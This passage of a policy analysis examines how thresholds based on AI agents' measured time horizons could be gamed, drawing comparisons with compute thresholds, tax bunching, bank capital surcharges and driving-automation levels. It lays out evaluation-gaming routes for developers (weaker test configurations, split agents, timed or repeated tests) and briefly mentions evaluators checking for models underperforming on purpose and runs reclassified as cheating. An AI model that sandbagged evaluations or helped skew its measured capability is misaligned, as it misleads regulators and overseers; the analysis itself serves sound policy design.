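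Regulators would also find bunching among AI agents harder to prove. Sallee and Slemrod could rule out chance because they had 249 models on either side of the steps. With 25 agents near a threshold, a similar split of 15 to 10 would arise by chance about one time in five. Their Canadian comparison suggests that, when numbers are small, it is better to follow each product from one version to the next. If a developer's agents had been improving steadily and three successive versions then scored just below the threshold, the pattern would be suspicious even if a count of all agents on the market showed nothing unusual.

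## How could a developer land just below an autonomy threshold, and what does measurement error add?

A developer can end up below an autonomy threshold by making its agent less autonomous, changing what the regulator measures, or choosing when the measurement happens. Carmakers and taxpayers have done the equivalent of all three. The autonomy test would also have a large random error, so chance would decide which side of the threshold some developers landed on.

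The illustrative law is the same as before. Its duties cost 12 million dollars a year at 8 hours and above, and each extra hour is worth 2 million dollars a year.

### Limiting the agent

A developer can cap how long its agent runs before it has to stop, or remove tools such as code execution. These limits do reduce the agent's autonomy if every customer receives the limited version. A time cap has to be tight because agents work faster than people. An agent that is four times as fast (an illustrative figure) needs about two hours for a task that takes a person eight, so an 8-hour cap would barely restrict it.

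Customers can undo some of these limits. They can recover much of the benefit of a longer run by restarting the agent after each capped session and giving it the notes from the last one. They can also connect the agent to their own tools to replace those the developer removed. Car owners similarly buy kits to disable a gearbox's fuel-saving feature. A regulator would therefore learn more from records of how customers use an agent than from its settings at sale.

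### Testing a weaker configuration

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent on the test tasks within limits on time and tokens, the units of text a model processes. A developer that controlled these choices could submit its agent with few tools or a small token budget and sell a better version, so the score would not measure the agent people use.

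Even good-faith choices of set-up can change the score. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with two evaluation systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the first system and 164 on the second, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. When METR compared three models on a larger set of tasks, the differences between the systems almost disappeared, so some of the earlier gap was probably noise.

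The choice of tasks matters far more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. An agent with a 10-hour horizon on software tasks might score between 6 and 15 minutes if its developer could register it as a computer-use product.

METR already has some protection against misleadingly low scores because it checks whether a model had enough tokens and looks for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. But GPT-5's score did not determine any legal duty. If a low score saved a developer $12 million a year, a regulator would need penalties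 for false answers and could also ask evaluators to buy the agent as ordinary customers and test that version.

A developer can also lower its agent's score by improving the agent. In a March analysis, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A few careless failures on easy tasks force METR's curve of success against task length to slope gently. Without them, the curve can be steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. Fixing trivial mistakes could therefore take an agent from just above a threshold based on 50 percent success to below it, but the same repair could push an agent above a threshold based on 80 percent.

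### Dividing the work or modifying an existing model

A time horizon doesn't measure how many short jobs an agent does, so a developer could sell a team of agents that each handle a short piece of a project. Each agent might score below 8 hours when tested alone, though together they finish work that would take a person weeks. Slemrod had heard of a similar response to Jerusalem's property tax, in which some people buy two adjoining flats, each below the 120-square-metre threshold, and knock down the wall between them.

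A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several agents, but only if the project divides easily. METR's typical long task, debugging a complicated system, does not, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. A regulator could also test the whole product, including the software that coordinates the agents, and give the agents one combined score.

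Modifying a model raises a similar question about what counts as one agent. If a law required a new test only after a major change, a developer could make many small changes to an agent that had already passed without triggering a new test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add the changes together or test the current version at fixed intervals.

### Choosing the date

Slemrod argues that people respond to taxes most strongly by changing the dates of transactions, and cites Wall Street bonuses as evidence. Firms used to pay about a third of bonuses at the end of the year and two-thirds at the start of the next, but they reversed the proportions when the top US income tax rate was about to rise in 1993. AI developers could similarly release agents before a law took effect, if the law exempted agents already on the market.

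A developer could also test an agent early and keep improving it afterwards. An agent that scored 6 hours two months before release, and then improved at the recent general pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, would have a horizon of about 8.8 hours on release day. Requiring a test of the released version, and another after each large update, would close most of that gap but take many more tests. An evaluation by METR takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

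A law must therefore specify how to treat agents that have no score yet. If they counted as below the threshold, each month of delay in testing would save a developer $1 million. If they counted as above it, developers would pay for delays caused by the evaluator's backlog.

### Loopholes in compute thresholds

AI laws already use training compute to set thresholds, and legal researchers have studied how developers could stay below them without giving up capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025. The paper describes four techniques for avoiding the thresholds and proposes a patch for each.

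| Technique | What the developer does | Possible gain | Proposed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | The extra compute may not count | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an older one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover every model whose "teacher" is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
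| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model and trains those | 20 to 76 percent less compute | In the EU, lower the threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 |
| Extra inference | Spends more compute on each request after training | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

The 15 percent figure comes from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Under this formula, 14.4 percent more compute reduces the model's error by 2 percent, which Pistillo and Villalobos treat as the smallest improvement that stands out from noise. They regard fine-tuning below that level as routine adjustment that regulators could not track. They would add up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid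 the rule by doing five rounds of 10 percent each. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute, which their rule would miss.

Model reuse is harder to account for with a single reduction in the compute threshold, because the savings vary. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best models trained from a teacher matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. In another case, the saving was fiftyfold. A tenfold reduction in the threshold would be too strict for the first and too lenient for the second. Covering every model whose teacher is above the threshold avoids this problem, but a developer could train a large teacher, never release it and sell only the student, so the rule works only if regulators also know about models that companies keep for internal use.

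Extra inference is the loophole most relevant to autonomy, since an agent that works for hours spends its compute on inference. Under the proposed patch, a model trained with 10^24 operations that used a thousand times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 model. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this much inference makes every request expensive, which may put developers off. The patch would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding. Extra inference can replace even more training in those fields, so regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

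The proposed patches address the claim that compute thresholds are useless, but they are still thresholds, so a rule that starts at 15 percent gives developers a reason to stop at 14. Each conversion factor also needs regular updates as techniques improve. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the arguments for and against compute thresholds and concludes that they remain a useful first filter but cannot cover what happens after training.

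A threshold based on time horizon would avoid these four loopholes, because evaluators score the finished agent however its developer built it. The developer would gain nothing by replacing training with inference if the test included the inference. The remaining weakness is that the tested agent may differ from the one in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Developers who avoid a threshold exploit the difference between the two. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned that the EU figure rewards companies for getting models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

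### Have developers aimed below 10^25 or 10^26?

If developers aimed to land just below the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a count of models by training compute should show an excess there. Pistillo and Villalobos report from Epoch AI's database that, at the end of December 2024, about 20 models were above 10^25 and no known model was above 10^26. These totals can't show bunching, which would appear only in a count of models just below each threshold.

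No model exceeded 10^26 operations, probably because the largest training runs at the time had not reached that size, rather than because developers were staying below the US reporting threshold, which was also 10^26. The leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, according to a figure David Sacks cited, so their developers have passed both thresholds. Smaller developers may still have held back, but that would be hard to detect in the data.

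One reason is the small number of models. If the 20 models between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the same density continued below, about two models would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Four or more would fall there by chance about one time in seven. A 25 percent error in a compute estimate is also enough to move a model across the whole band.

The other reason is that many models have no public compute estimate, and a developer just below a threshold has the most to lose by publishing one. The EU requires notification from providers whose models meet the 10^25 condition, so the Commission gets the least information about models just below it, which a study of bunching would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary approach all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent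 technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a partial check today, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But they don't cover companies that train on their own machines, and no single provider can see the whole of a training run divided among several.

The evidence therefore neither shows that AI developers aim to land just below thresholds nor rules it out. More models may provide better evidence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 84 in between. At that density, about eight models would fall in the band just below 10^25, and sixteen or more would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Counting the models in that band would still depend on developers disclosing their compute figures.

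### How large is the error in a time horizon?

Suppose an agent's true time horizon is 10 hours and the test has a standard deviation of half a doubling. About two-thirds of its scores would then fall between 7.1 and 14.1 hours, since half a doubling is a factor of 1.41. Published confidence intervals show whether this assumption is realistic. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so

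standard deviation in doublings = log₂(upper end / lower end) / 3.92.

| Model | 95 percent interval | Standard deviation, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74 to 201 minutes | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.93 |

The first three intervals come from METR and the last from Cotra. Half a doubling is a fair assumption for models near the middle of METR's range but too small for those near the top. METR's note on limitations gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose published horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the main researchers wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

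Most of this error comes from the choice of tasks. After the January 2026 update, METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Changing the suite raised GPT-5's estimate from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. If a law had set its threshold at 3 hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it because METR added, removed and revised tasks.

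The choice of tasks and the way the curve is fitted add more uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, so an 8-hour threshold would fall between the two scores. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Other reasonable ways to fit the curve lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, which could also bring a 12-hour score below 8 hours.

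### One test or several

For the agent with a true horizon of 10 hours, the probability that one test puts it below the 8-hour threshold is

P(score < 8) = Φ(log₂(8/10) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.64) = 0.26.

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. About a quarter of the time, the developer avoids the duties without changing its agent or the test.

If the developer can take three independent tests and submit the lowest score, it avoids the duties unless all three scores reach 8 hours. Each score has a 0.74 chance of reaching 8 hours, so the probability of avoiding the duties is 1 − 0.74³ = 0.59, rising to 0.95 with ten tests. After a first score above the threshold, one more test has a 0.26 chance of saving 12 million dollars a year, so the developer would pay up to about 3.1 million dollars for it.

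A regulator could use the median of the three scores instead. The agent would land below 8 hours only if at least two scores did, which has a probability of 3 × 0.26² × 0.74 + 0.26³ = 0.17. Averaging all the tests would also help, provided the developer has to report every one, as carmakers must. Using the highest of the three scores would be unfair to developers of weaker agents, because an agent with a true horizon of 6 hours would trigger the full duties about half the time.

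These figures assume that errors are independent across tests. Tests that use the same tasks share much of their error, since an agent that happens to suit the tasks will do well every time. METR similarly says that its intervals, which allow for a different choice of tasks, overstate the variation between runs. If, for illustration, half of the variance were shared, the lowest of three tests would fall below 8 hours with probability 0.48 instead of 0.59. If all of it were shared, every retest would give the same result, and the probability would stay at 0.26. Retesting on the same tasks therefore gives a developer less chance of obtaining a low score through repetition, but it also gives the regulator less protection against a wrong score.

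### How error changes the expected burden

Because of the error, the average cost of the duties no longer jumps at 8 hours of true time horizon. For an agent with a true horizon of h hours that takes one test,

average burden = 12 × Φ(log₂(h/8) / 0.5) million dollars a year.

| True horizon (illustrative) | Chance of a score of 8 hours or more | Average burden, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
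| 4 hours | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 6 hours | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 10 hours | 0.74 | 8.9 |
| 12 hours | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| 16 hours | 0.98 | 11.7 |

Measurement error turns the cliff-edge into a slope on average, but each developer still pays either 12 million dollars or nothing. Among a hundred developers with 10-hour agents, about 74 would pay and 26 would not. Among a hundred with 6-hour agents, 20 would pay for agents that the legislature meant to exempt.

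The average burden rises fastest at a true horizon of about 7 hours, by 1.8 million dollars per hour. Each extra hour is worth 2 million dollars to the developer, so a developer that cares only about the average result now gains from every extra hour and has no reason to hold back. If the standard deviation of the measurement error were a quarter of a doubling, the burden would rise by up to 3.5 million dollars per hour, and the developer would hold back again.

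Measurement error makes a developer more cautious with a niche agent whose extra hours are worth only $500,000 each. Without error, the developer would stop just under 8 hours if the agent could reach anything up to 32. With error, stopping there would leave about an even chance of paying $12 million, so the developer would do best to stop near 4 hours, and would do so for any agent that could reach up to about 27 hours.

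Measurement error smooths the incentive only if the developer doesn't know its score in advance. A company that could run the official test privately would adjust its agent until the agent scored below the threshold. It would then face the original cliff-edge, but based on the measured score instead of the true horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but developers can build similar ones and partly predict their scores.

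### Disputes near the threshold

Slemrod compares the resulting disputes to complaints about grades. If a professor gives marks from 0 to 100, every student has some reason to argue for another point. With letter grades, only students near a boundary have a reason to complain, but they complain more vigorously.

Suppose an agent scores 10 hours, and its developer argues that the correct score is 7.1 hours, one standard deviation lower. At the cliff-edge, winning that argument saves the developer 12 million dollars a year. On a sliding scale that charges 1 million dollars per hour of time horizon, up to 12 million, it saves 2.9 million.

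The number of disputes depends on what a dispute costs. The next table assumes one agent for each hour of measured horizon, and a developer that disputes its score whenever lowering it by one standard deviation would save more than the dispute costs.

| Cost of a dispute, millions of dollars (illustrative) | Disputes at the cliff-edge | Disputes on the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 | about 15 |
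| 2 | about 3 | about 7 |
| 4 | about 3 | none |

Under the cliff-edge, only agents scored between 8 and 11.3 hours are close enough to the threshold to dispute, but each dispute has $12 million at stake. Under the sliding scale, no developer can save more than about $3.5 million, so disputes that are expensive to pursue disappear, while there are more of the cheap ones. A regulator would therefore see many more cases under the scale if appeals were quick and inexpensive, but more under the cliff-edge if they required expert witnesses and months of litigation.

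Slemrod adds that professors may prefer not to reveal who was close to a boundary. An AI regulator could hardly hide this, because a developer that owed $12 million would demand to see its score and how the evaluator calculated it.

A developer could contest many parts of a time horizon, including the choice of tasks, the estimated human times, the fitted curve and any runs that reviewers reclassified as cheating. Some disputes would affect many developers at once. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Under the illustrative law, a full 20 percent correction would take every agent scored between 8 and 10 hours below the threshold, and each developer could demand back 12 million dollars a year. On the sliding scale, every developer whose agent had scored below 15 hours could claim a refund,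 but of no more than 2.4 million, and developers of agents scored at 15 hours or more would still owe the 12 million maximum.

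## Does splitting one threshold into several tiers help?

Tiers shrink the jump in cost at each boundary, so a developer gives up less autonomy to stay below it. Suppose the legislature splits the 12 million dollars a year of duties into four steps of 3 million dollars, at 8, 11, 14 and 17 hours. Each extra hour is still worth 2 million dollars a year to the developer, and all the figures are illustrative.

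The held-back range at each step is 3 / 2 = 1.5 hours. Developers keep agents that could reach 8 to 9.5 hours just under 8, keep those that could reach 11 to 12.5 hours just under 11, and do the same at 14 and 17. The four ranges add up to 6 hours, as before, but no developer holds an agent back by more than 1.5 hours.

| Horizon the agent could reach (illustrative) | Horizon offered under one threshold | Horizon offered under four tiers | Duties under four tiers, millions of dollars a year |
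|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | just under 8 | just under 8 | 0 |
| 10 hours | just under 8 | 10 | 3 |
| 12 hours | just under 8 | just under 11 | 3 |
| 13 hours | just under 8 | 13 | 6 |
| 15 hours | 15 | just under 14 | 6 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| 18 hours | 18 | just under 17 | 9 |
| 19 hours | 19 | 19 | 12 |

With one agent for each hour of time horizon, developers withhold 2.25 million dollars of value a year at each step and 9 million across all four, compared with 36 million under the single threshold. More agents also come under some regulation, including the 10-hour and 13-hour agents, which developers kept below 8 hours and free of duties under the single threshold. But developers of the 15-hour and 18-hour agents, who did not limit them under the single threshold, now hold each back by about an hour.

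In general, if k equal steps replace one jump of J, each step costs J/k and holds back a range of J/(kv), where v is again the value of an extra hour. With n agents per hour,

value withheld = k × n × (J/k)² / (2v) = (1/k) × nJ² / (2v).

Splitting one threshold into k equal steps cuts the withheld value to 1/k of its original size, because the loss at each step grows with the square of the step's height.

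The result holds only if neighbouring steps are at least J/(kv) apart, which is 1.5 hours here. If the four steps were at 8, 9, 10 and 11 hours, going from 8 to just under 9 would earn a developer 2 million dollars and cost it 3 million, and stopping just under 10 or 11 would be worse still. The developer would go past 8 only if its agent could reach 14 hours, and the law would withhold 36 million dollars, just as it would with a single threshold.

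An extra hour is worth more for some products than for others, so the same tiers can be far enough apart for one agent and too close for another. Steps of $3 million every 3 hours work only for agents whose extra hours are worth more than $1 million each. Each extra hour is worth half a million dollars for the niche agent from the earlier example, so its developer would still keep it just under 8 hours even if it could reach 32. Tiers therefore help least with products whose extra hours are worth little, which are the ones a cliff-edge restrains most.

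Tiers also change which agents are subject to the full duties. The duties on a 16-hour agent cost 9 million dollars instead of 12 million. If the legislature wanted all the duties in force by 8 hours, it could put the steps at 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then it would regulate weak agents that the original law did not cover.

### The cost of more boundaries

Each boundary needs a test precise enough to place agents on the correct side. If measurement error is half a doubling, as assumed earlier, an agent with a true horizon of 12.5 hours has only about a 27 percent chance of scoring in its correct tier, 11 to 14 hours. Under the single threshold, the same agent would land on the wrong side about 10 percent of the time. A one-tier mistake costs 3 million dollars, compared with 12 million for a mistake at the single threshold, so tiers make errors more frequent but less expensive.

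More developers would also have a reason to dispute their scores. Under the four tiers, the developer of any agent scored between 8 and 24 hours could save money by arguing the score down by one standard deviation. That makes about 16 possible disputes, each worth 3 or 6 million dollars, compared with 3 under the single threshold. If each dispute cost 4 million dollars, about 5 of the 16 would still be worthwhile.

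A regulator can weigh these costs against the gain from smaller steps. If each boundary costs c million dollars a year in tests and disputes, the total cost of k steps is

36 / k + c × k,

which is lowest when k is close to the square root of 36 / c. At 1 million dollars per boundary, the best number is six. At 4 million, it is three, and at 9 million, two. The gains also shrink quickly. Going from one step to two saves 18 million dollars, and going from four to five saves 1.8 million.

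Rapid AI progress is a reason to use fewer tiers. If measured autonomy doubled every 3.6 months, a leading agent would go from 8 to 17 hours in about four months, and its developer would face four sets of new duties in that time.

### Lighter rules for smaller firms

Tiers can be worthwhile even if no one games them. In the 1980s, the economists William Brock and David Evans analysed the case for lighter rules on smaller firms. The argument starts from the observation that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, while the harm a firm can do tends to grow with its size.

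Suppose the full duties cost every developer 12 million dollars a year and prevent 20 dollars of harm per user (illustrative figures again). For a developer with 100,000 users, they would prevent 2 million dollars of harm at six times that cost. They pay for themselves only above 600,000 users. Now suppose a lighter package costs 3 million dollars and prevents 8 dollars of harm per user. The best policy then has three tiers:

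- no duties below 375,000 users, where even the light package costs more than it prevents
- the light package from 375,000 to 750,000 users
- the full duties above 750,000 users

The middle tier is worth having only because the light package prevents more harm per dollar than the full one. If the light package prevented $4 of harm per user instead of $8, it would not be the best choice at any number of users, and there should be no middle tier.

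This argument supports tiers based on size, such as the revenue test in California's SB 53. It supports tiers based on autonomy only if more autonomous agents cause more harm, or if the benefits of stronger safeguards begin to exceed their costs as autonomy rises. Tiers based on size also give firms a reason to stay small, as the Finnish payroll tax did.

### The surcharge on systemic banks

Bank regulators have used a tiered system based on a numerical score for years, and they have now proposed narrowing the tiers because of how banks behave near the boundaries. The largest banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, because their failure would damage the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes the American version.

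A large US bank calculates a score from five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard its services would be to replace. For each indicator in these categories, the bank divides its own amount by a worldwide total, then expresses the weighted sum in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the worldwide total on every indicator would score 300. A bank that scores 130 or more becomes a global systemically important bank and faces a capital surcharge of at least 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

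The bank then calculates a second score under a method used only in the United States. This method swaps the replaceability category for a measure of short-term borrowing from financial markets, and it multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with worldwide totals. The higher of the two surcharges applies. The US method produces surcharges about twice as high on average, so it usually sets the bank's surcharge.

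Under the current US method, a bank that scores from 130 to 229 has a capital surcharge of 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge is 1.5 percent for scores from 230 to 329, and each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point. For example, a bank with 1 trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets would have to hold 5 billion dollars more capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

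Banks can tell in advance where these boundaries lie. The Federal Reserve chose fixed multipliers for its 2015 rule partly so that each bank would know which actions would lower its surcharge. Under the international method, a bank's score also depends on what its competitors do. Fixed multipliers make capital planning easier, but they also make it easier for a bank to aim for the top of a band.

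#### Lower scores on 31 December

For most of the indicators, only the value on 31 December counts. The Federal Reserve has observed that scores under the US method cluster near the upper limit of a band, especially at year-end. Only eight American banks pay the surcharge, so the clustering is weak evidence by itself. The Federal Reserve also cites research on particular indicators, including an analysis by Berry, Khan and Rezende, which found that American systemic banks cut their holdings of over-the-counter derivatives at year-end more than other banks did. This is more convincing because a seasonal pattern shared by all banks cannot explain the difference.

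These reductions are avoidance responses, since a bank that shrinks for one day is about as dangerous as before on every other day. According to the Federal Reserve, the year-end patterns can also disrupt liquidity in some financial markets.

The average reduction seems small. The Federal Reserve estimates that using averages over the year would raise scores under the US method by about 2 percent. The estimate relies on quarterly data, so it would miss any reduction that banks repeat at the end of every quarter. For a bank with a score of 700, 2 percent is 14 points. That makes no difference in the middle of a band, but it saves half a percentage point if the bank would otherwise be just above a boundary.

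#### Narrower steps and averaged data

In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing the surcharge's steps of 0.5 percentage points with steps of 0.1 and averaging more of the data. It has since withdrawn that proposal and published a new one, in March 2026, with the same two changes. Under the new version, each 20 points of score would add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge.

| Score under the US method | Current surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
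|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 230 | 1.5 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 280 | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 329 | 1.5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 330 | 2.0 percent | 1.8 percent |

A bank in the middle of a current band would have the same capital requirement as now, one near the top would have a requirement up to 0.2 percentage points higher, and one near the bottom up to 0.2 points lower. The bank with 1 trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets would need 1 billion dollars of extra capital when it crossed a boundary, instead of 5 billion.

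Suppose the single step in the running example were split into five. Assume for illustration that each billion dollars of extra capital costs the bank 50 million dollars a year, and that each point of score reflects business worth 10 million a year. Under the present single step, the bank would give up as many as 25 points of business to stay below a boundary, compared with at most 5 under the narrower steps. A quarter of all scores would still fall in a range where the bank holds back business, but the value of the business withheld would fall to a fifth of its present level.

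Narrow steps do much less to prevent banks from reducing their scores at year-end. Suppose a bank can trim 14 points from its score for one day at almost no cost. With bands of 100 points, it has a 14 percent chance of being close enough to a boundary to save 0.5 percentage points, for an average saving of 0.07. With bands of 20 points, it has a 70 percent chance of saving 0.1, which gives the same average. The narrow steps spread the same gain across more banks in smaller amounts. Only averaging scores over the year removes the gain, because a bank would then have to keep its score down all year.

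For that reason, the choice of data to average matters as much as the width of the bands. Under the proposal, systemic banks would report daily averages for positions they can trade quickly, such as derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly averages for assets that are hard to sell or value. The Federal Reserve considers daily figures for those assets too burdensome for the small gain in accuracy.

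The proposal leaves two large steps in place. The surcharge would still jump from nothing to 1 percent when a bank first becomes systemically important, ten times as large as each later step. Large banks below that line would report only quarter-end figures, not daily or monthly averages. The Federal Reserve reasons that these banks generally have less incentive to manage their figures. That is true of most of them, but a bank with a score of 125 has more to gain from a low figure than any bank already above the line.

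The international method's bands would also stay the same, to keep American rules consistent with those of the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets the global standard. In March 2024, the committee consulted on averaging its own data more often.

#### What has happened to the proposal

The 2023 version would have raised requirements for several banks. *Six US G-Sibs face higher surcharges under Fed's proposals*, an analysis by Risk Quantum, estimated that JP Morgan, Citi and Bank of America each risked a surcharge increase of 0.3 percentage points. The 2026 version would lower scores under the US method by 22 percent in aggregate, mainly because it reduces the fixed multipliers and gives less weight to short-term borrowing. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, banking and securities trade groups called the new version an improvement and asked the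 Federal Reserve to finish it promptly. Their support is weak evidence for narrow steps in themselves, since the package also lowers the banks' requirements.

By early December 2026 the Federal Reserve had not adopted the final rule. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to complete the surcharge framework shortly, but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The next day Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that the gap between American and international surcharges was the widest on record, with six US banks facing higher surcharges at home.

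Part of that gap comes from the fixed multipliers. The Federal Reserve reports that from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' scores rose by 18 percent under the US method and fell by 3 percent under the international one. It attributes much of the difference to inflation and economic growth, which raise dollar amounts without making a bank more important to the financial system. The proposal would adjust the multipliers each year for growth in the US economy, using a three-year average. Tiers set at fixed time horizons, in hours, would go out of date in the same way, but within months.

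### Size categories for other American banks

The United States has also divided one threshold into categories. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. A 2018 law raised that figure to 250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to some banks above 100 billion. In 2019 regulators set up four categories.

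| Category | Which banks |
|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks |
| II | At least 700 billion dollars in assets, or 75 billion in activity across borders |
| III | At least 250 billion dollars in assets, or 75 billion in short-term market funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with at least 100 billion dollars in assets |

The single figure became eight: a systemic score, three asset thresholds and four tests of activities that can make a bank risky at any size. A bank enters a stricter category if it meets any one test, so it gains nothing by staying at 249 billion dollars in assets if it already has 80 billion in off-balance-sheet exposure. An AI law could similarly put an agent in a higher tier if it had either a long time horizon or access to payment systems. The drawback is that the regulator must measure every quantity and keep every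 number up to date.

The dollar thresholds in banking have already become outdated. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that the Federal Reserve planned to change these thresholds soon, and that banks hoped it would link them to economic growth. The Federal Reserve is working on a separate proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes. Bowman said that some of those thresholds had not changed in four decades.

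### Driving automation and the transfer of liability

The best-known tiers of autonomy are the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives or constantly supervises the car. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car still drives itself only in certain conditions, but no one has to take over within them. At level 5, it can drive itself anywhere.

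*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, explains how British law uses autonomy to decide who is responsible for harm. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects the user of a self-driving vehicle from civil claims. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer is liable instead. Insurers pay victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever could best have prevented the accident.

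In the brief's account of the law, the driver is responsible until the vehicle can drive itself, and then the company is. The brief presents this as a gradual transfer along a spectrum, but there is one main boundary. British law softens that boundary with a handover period, in which the vehicle must give the person enough time and warning to take control. The finer levels on either side do not each have their own liability rule.

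Transferring liability also creates a different incentive from imposing a new duty, because it moves an existing cost from the user to the developer. Suppose that crossing a boundary makes a developer responsible for 12 million dollars a year in expected claims that its customers used to bear. If those customers would pay 9 million dollars more for an agent without that risk, the developer would lose only 3 million by crossing, and the held-back range would shrink from 6 hours to 1.5. If customers ignored liability, the range would stay at 6 hours, and developers would have a reason to describe highly autonomous agents as mere assistants.

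Interface proposes five similar levels for AI agents. At levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, it begins to move to developers and to the companies that build agents into products, and at level 5 developers bear most of it. The scheme has five levels but only three descriptions of who is responsible, and a court could not use "begins to move" to divide a particular loss. The scheme may still help a judge decide how much care to expect from each side, which is Interface's main intended use for it.

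### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certifying agents under their five user-role levels. An independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue each agent a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results agreed with the developer's case. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

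The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, it must renew the certificate, with a quicker review for minor changes. This would address the problem of developers who test an agent early and then improve it, provided that someone notices the changes. Agents that change every few weeks would need a great many renewals.

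Feng and colleagues do not attach legal duties to the certificates, but they suggest testing agents at levels 2 and 3 on recognising when to ask the user, and agents at levels 4 and 5 on long-term planning. This difference in tests is a better basis for a boundary than a simple increase in cost, because each group fails in its own way.

If heavy duties depended on the certificate, developers would seek low levels. The proposal partly guards against this, because the developer has to prove that its agent will not exceed the certified level, and missing evidence counts against the developer. But the certificate describes how an agent behaves in a test, much as a bank's year-end figures describe one day. Checking how often users actually intervened over months of real use would be the equivalent of averaging a bank's figures over time.

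### Risk tiers for agents

Two frameworks published in 2026 sort agents into three tiers by combining autonomy with other characteristics. Neither has legal force.

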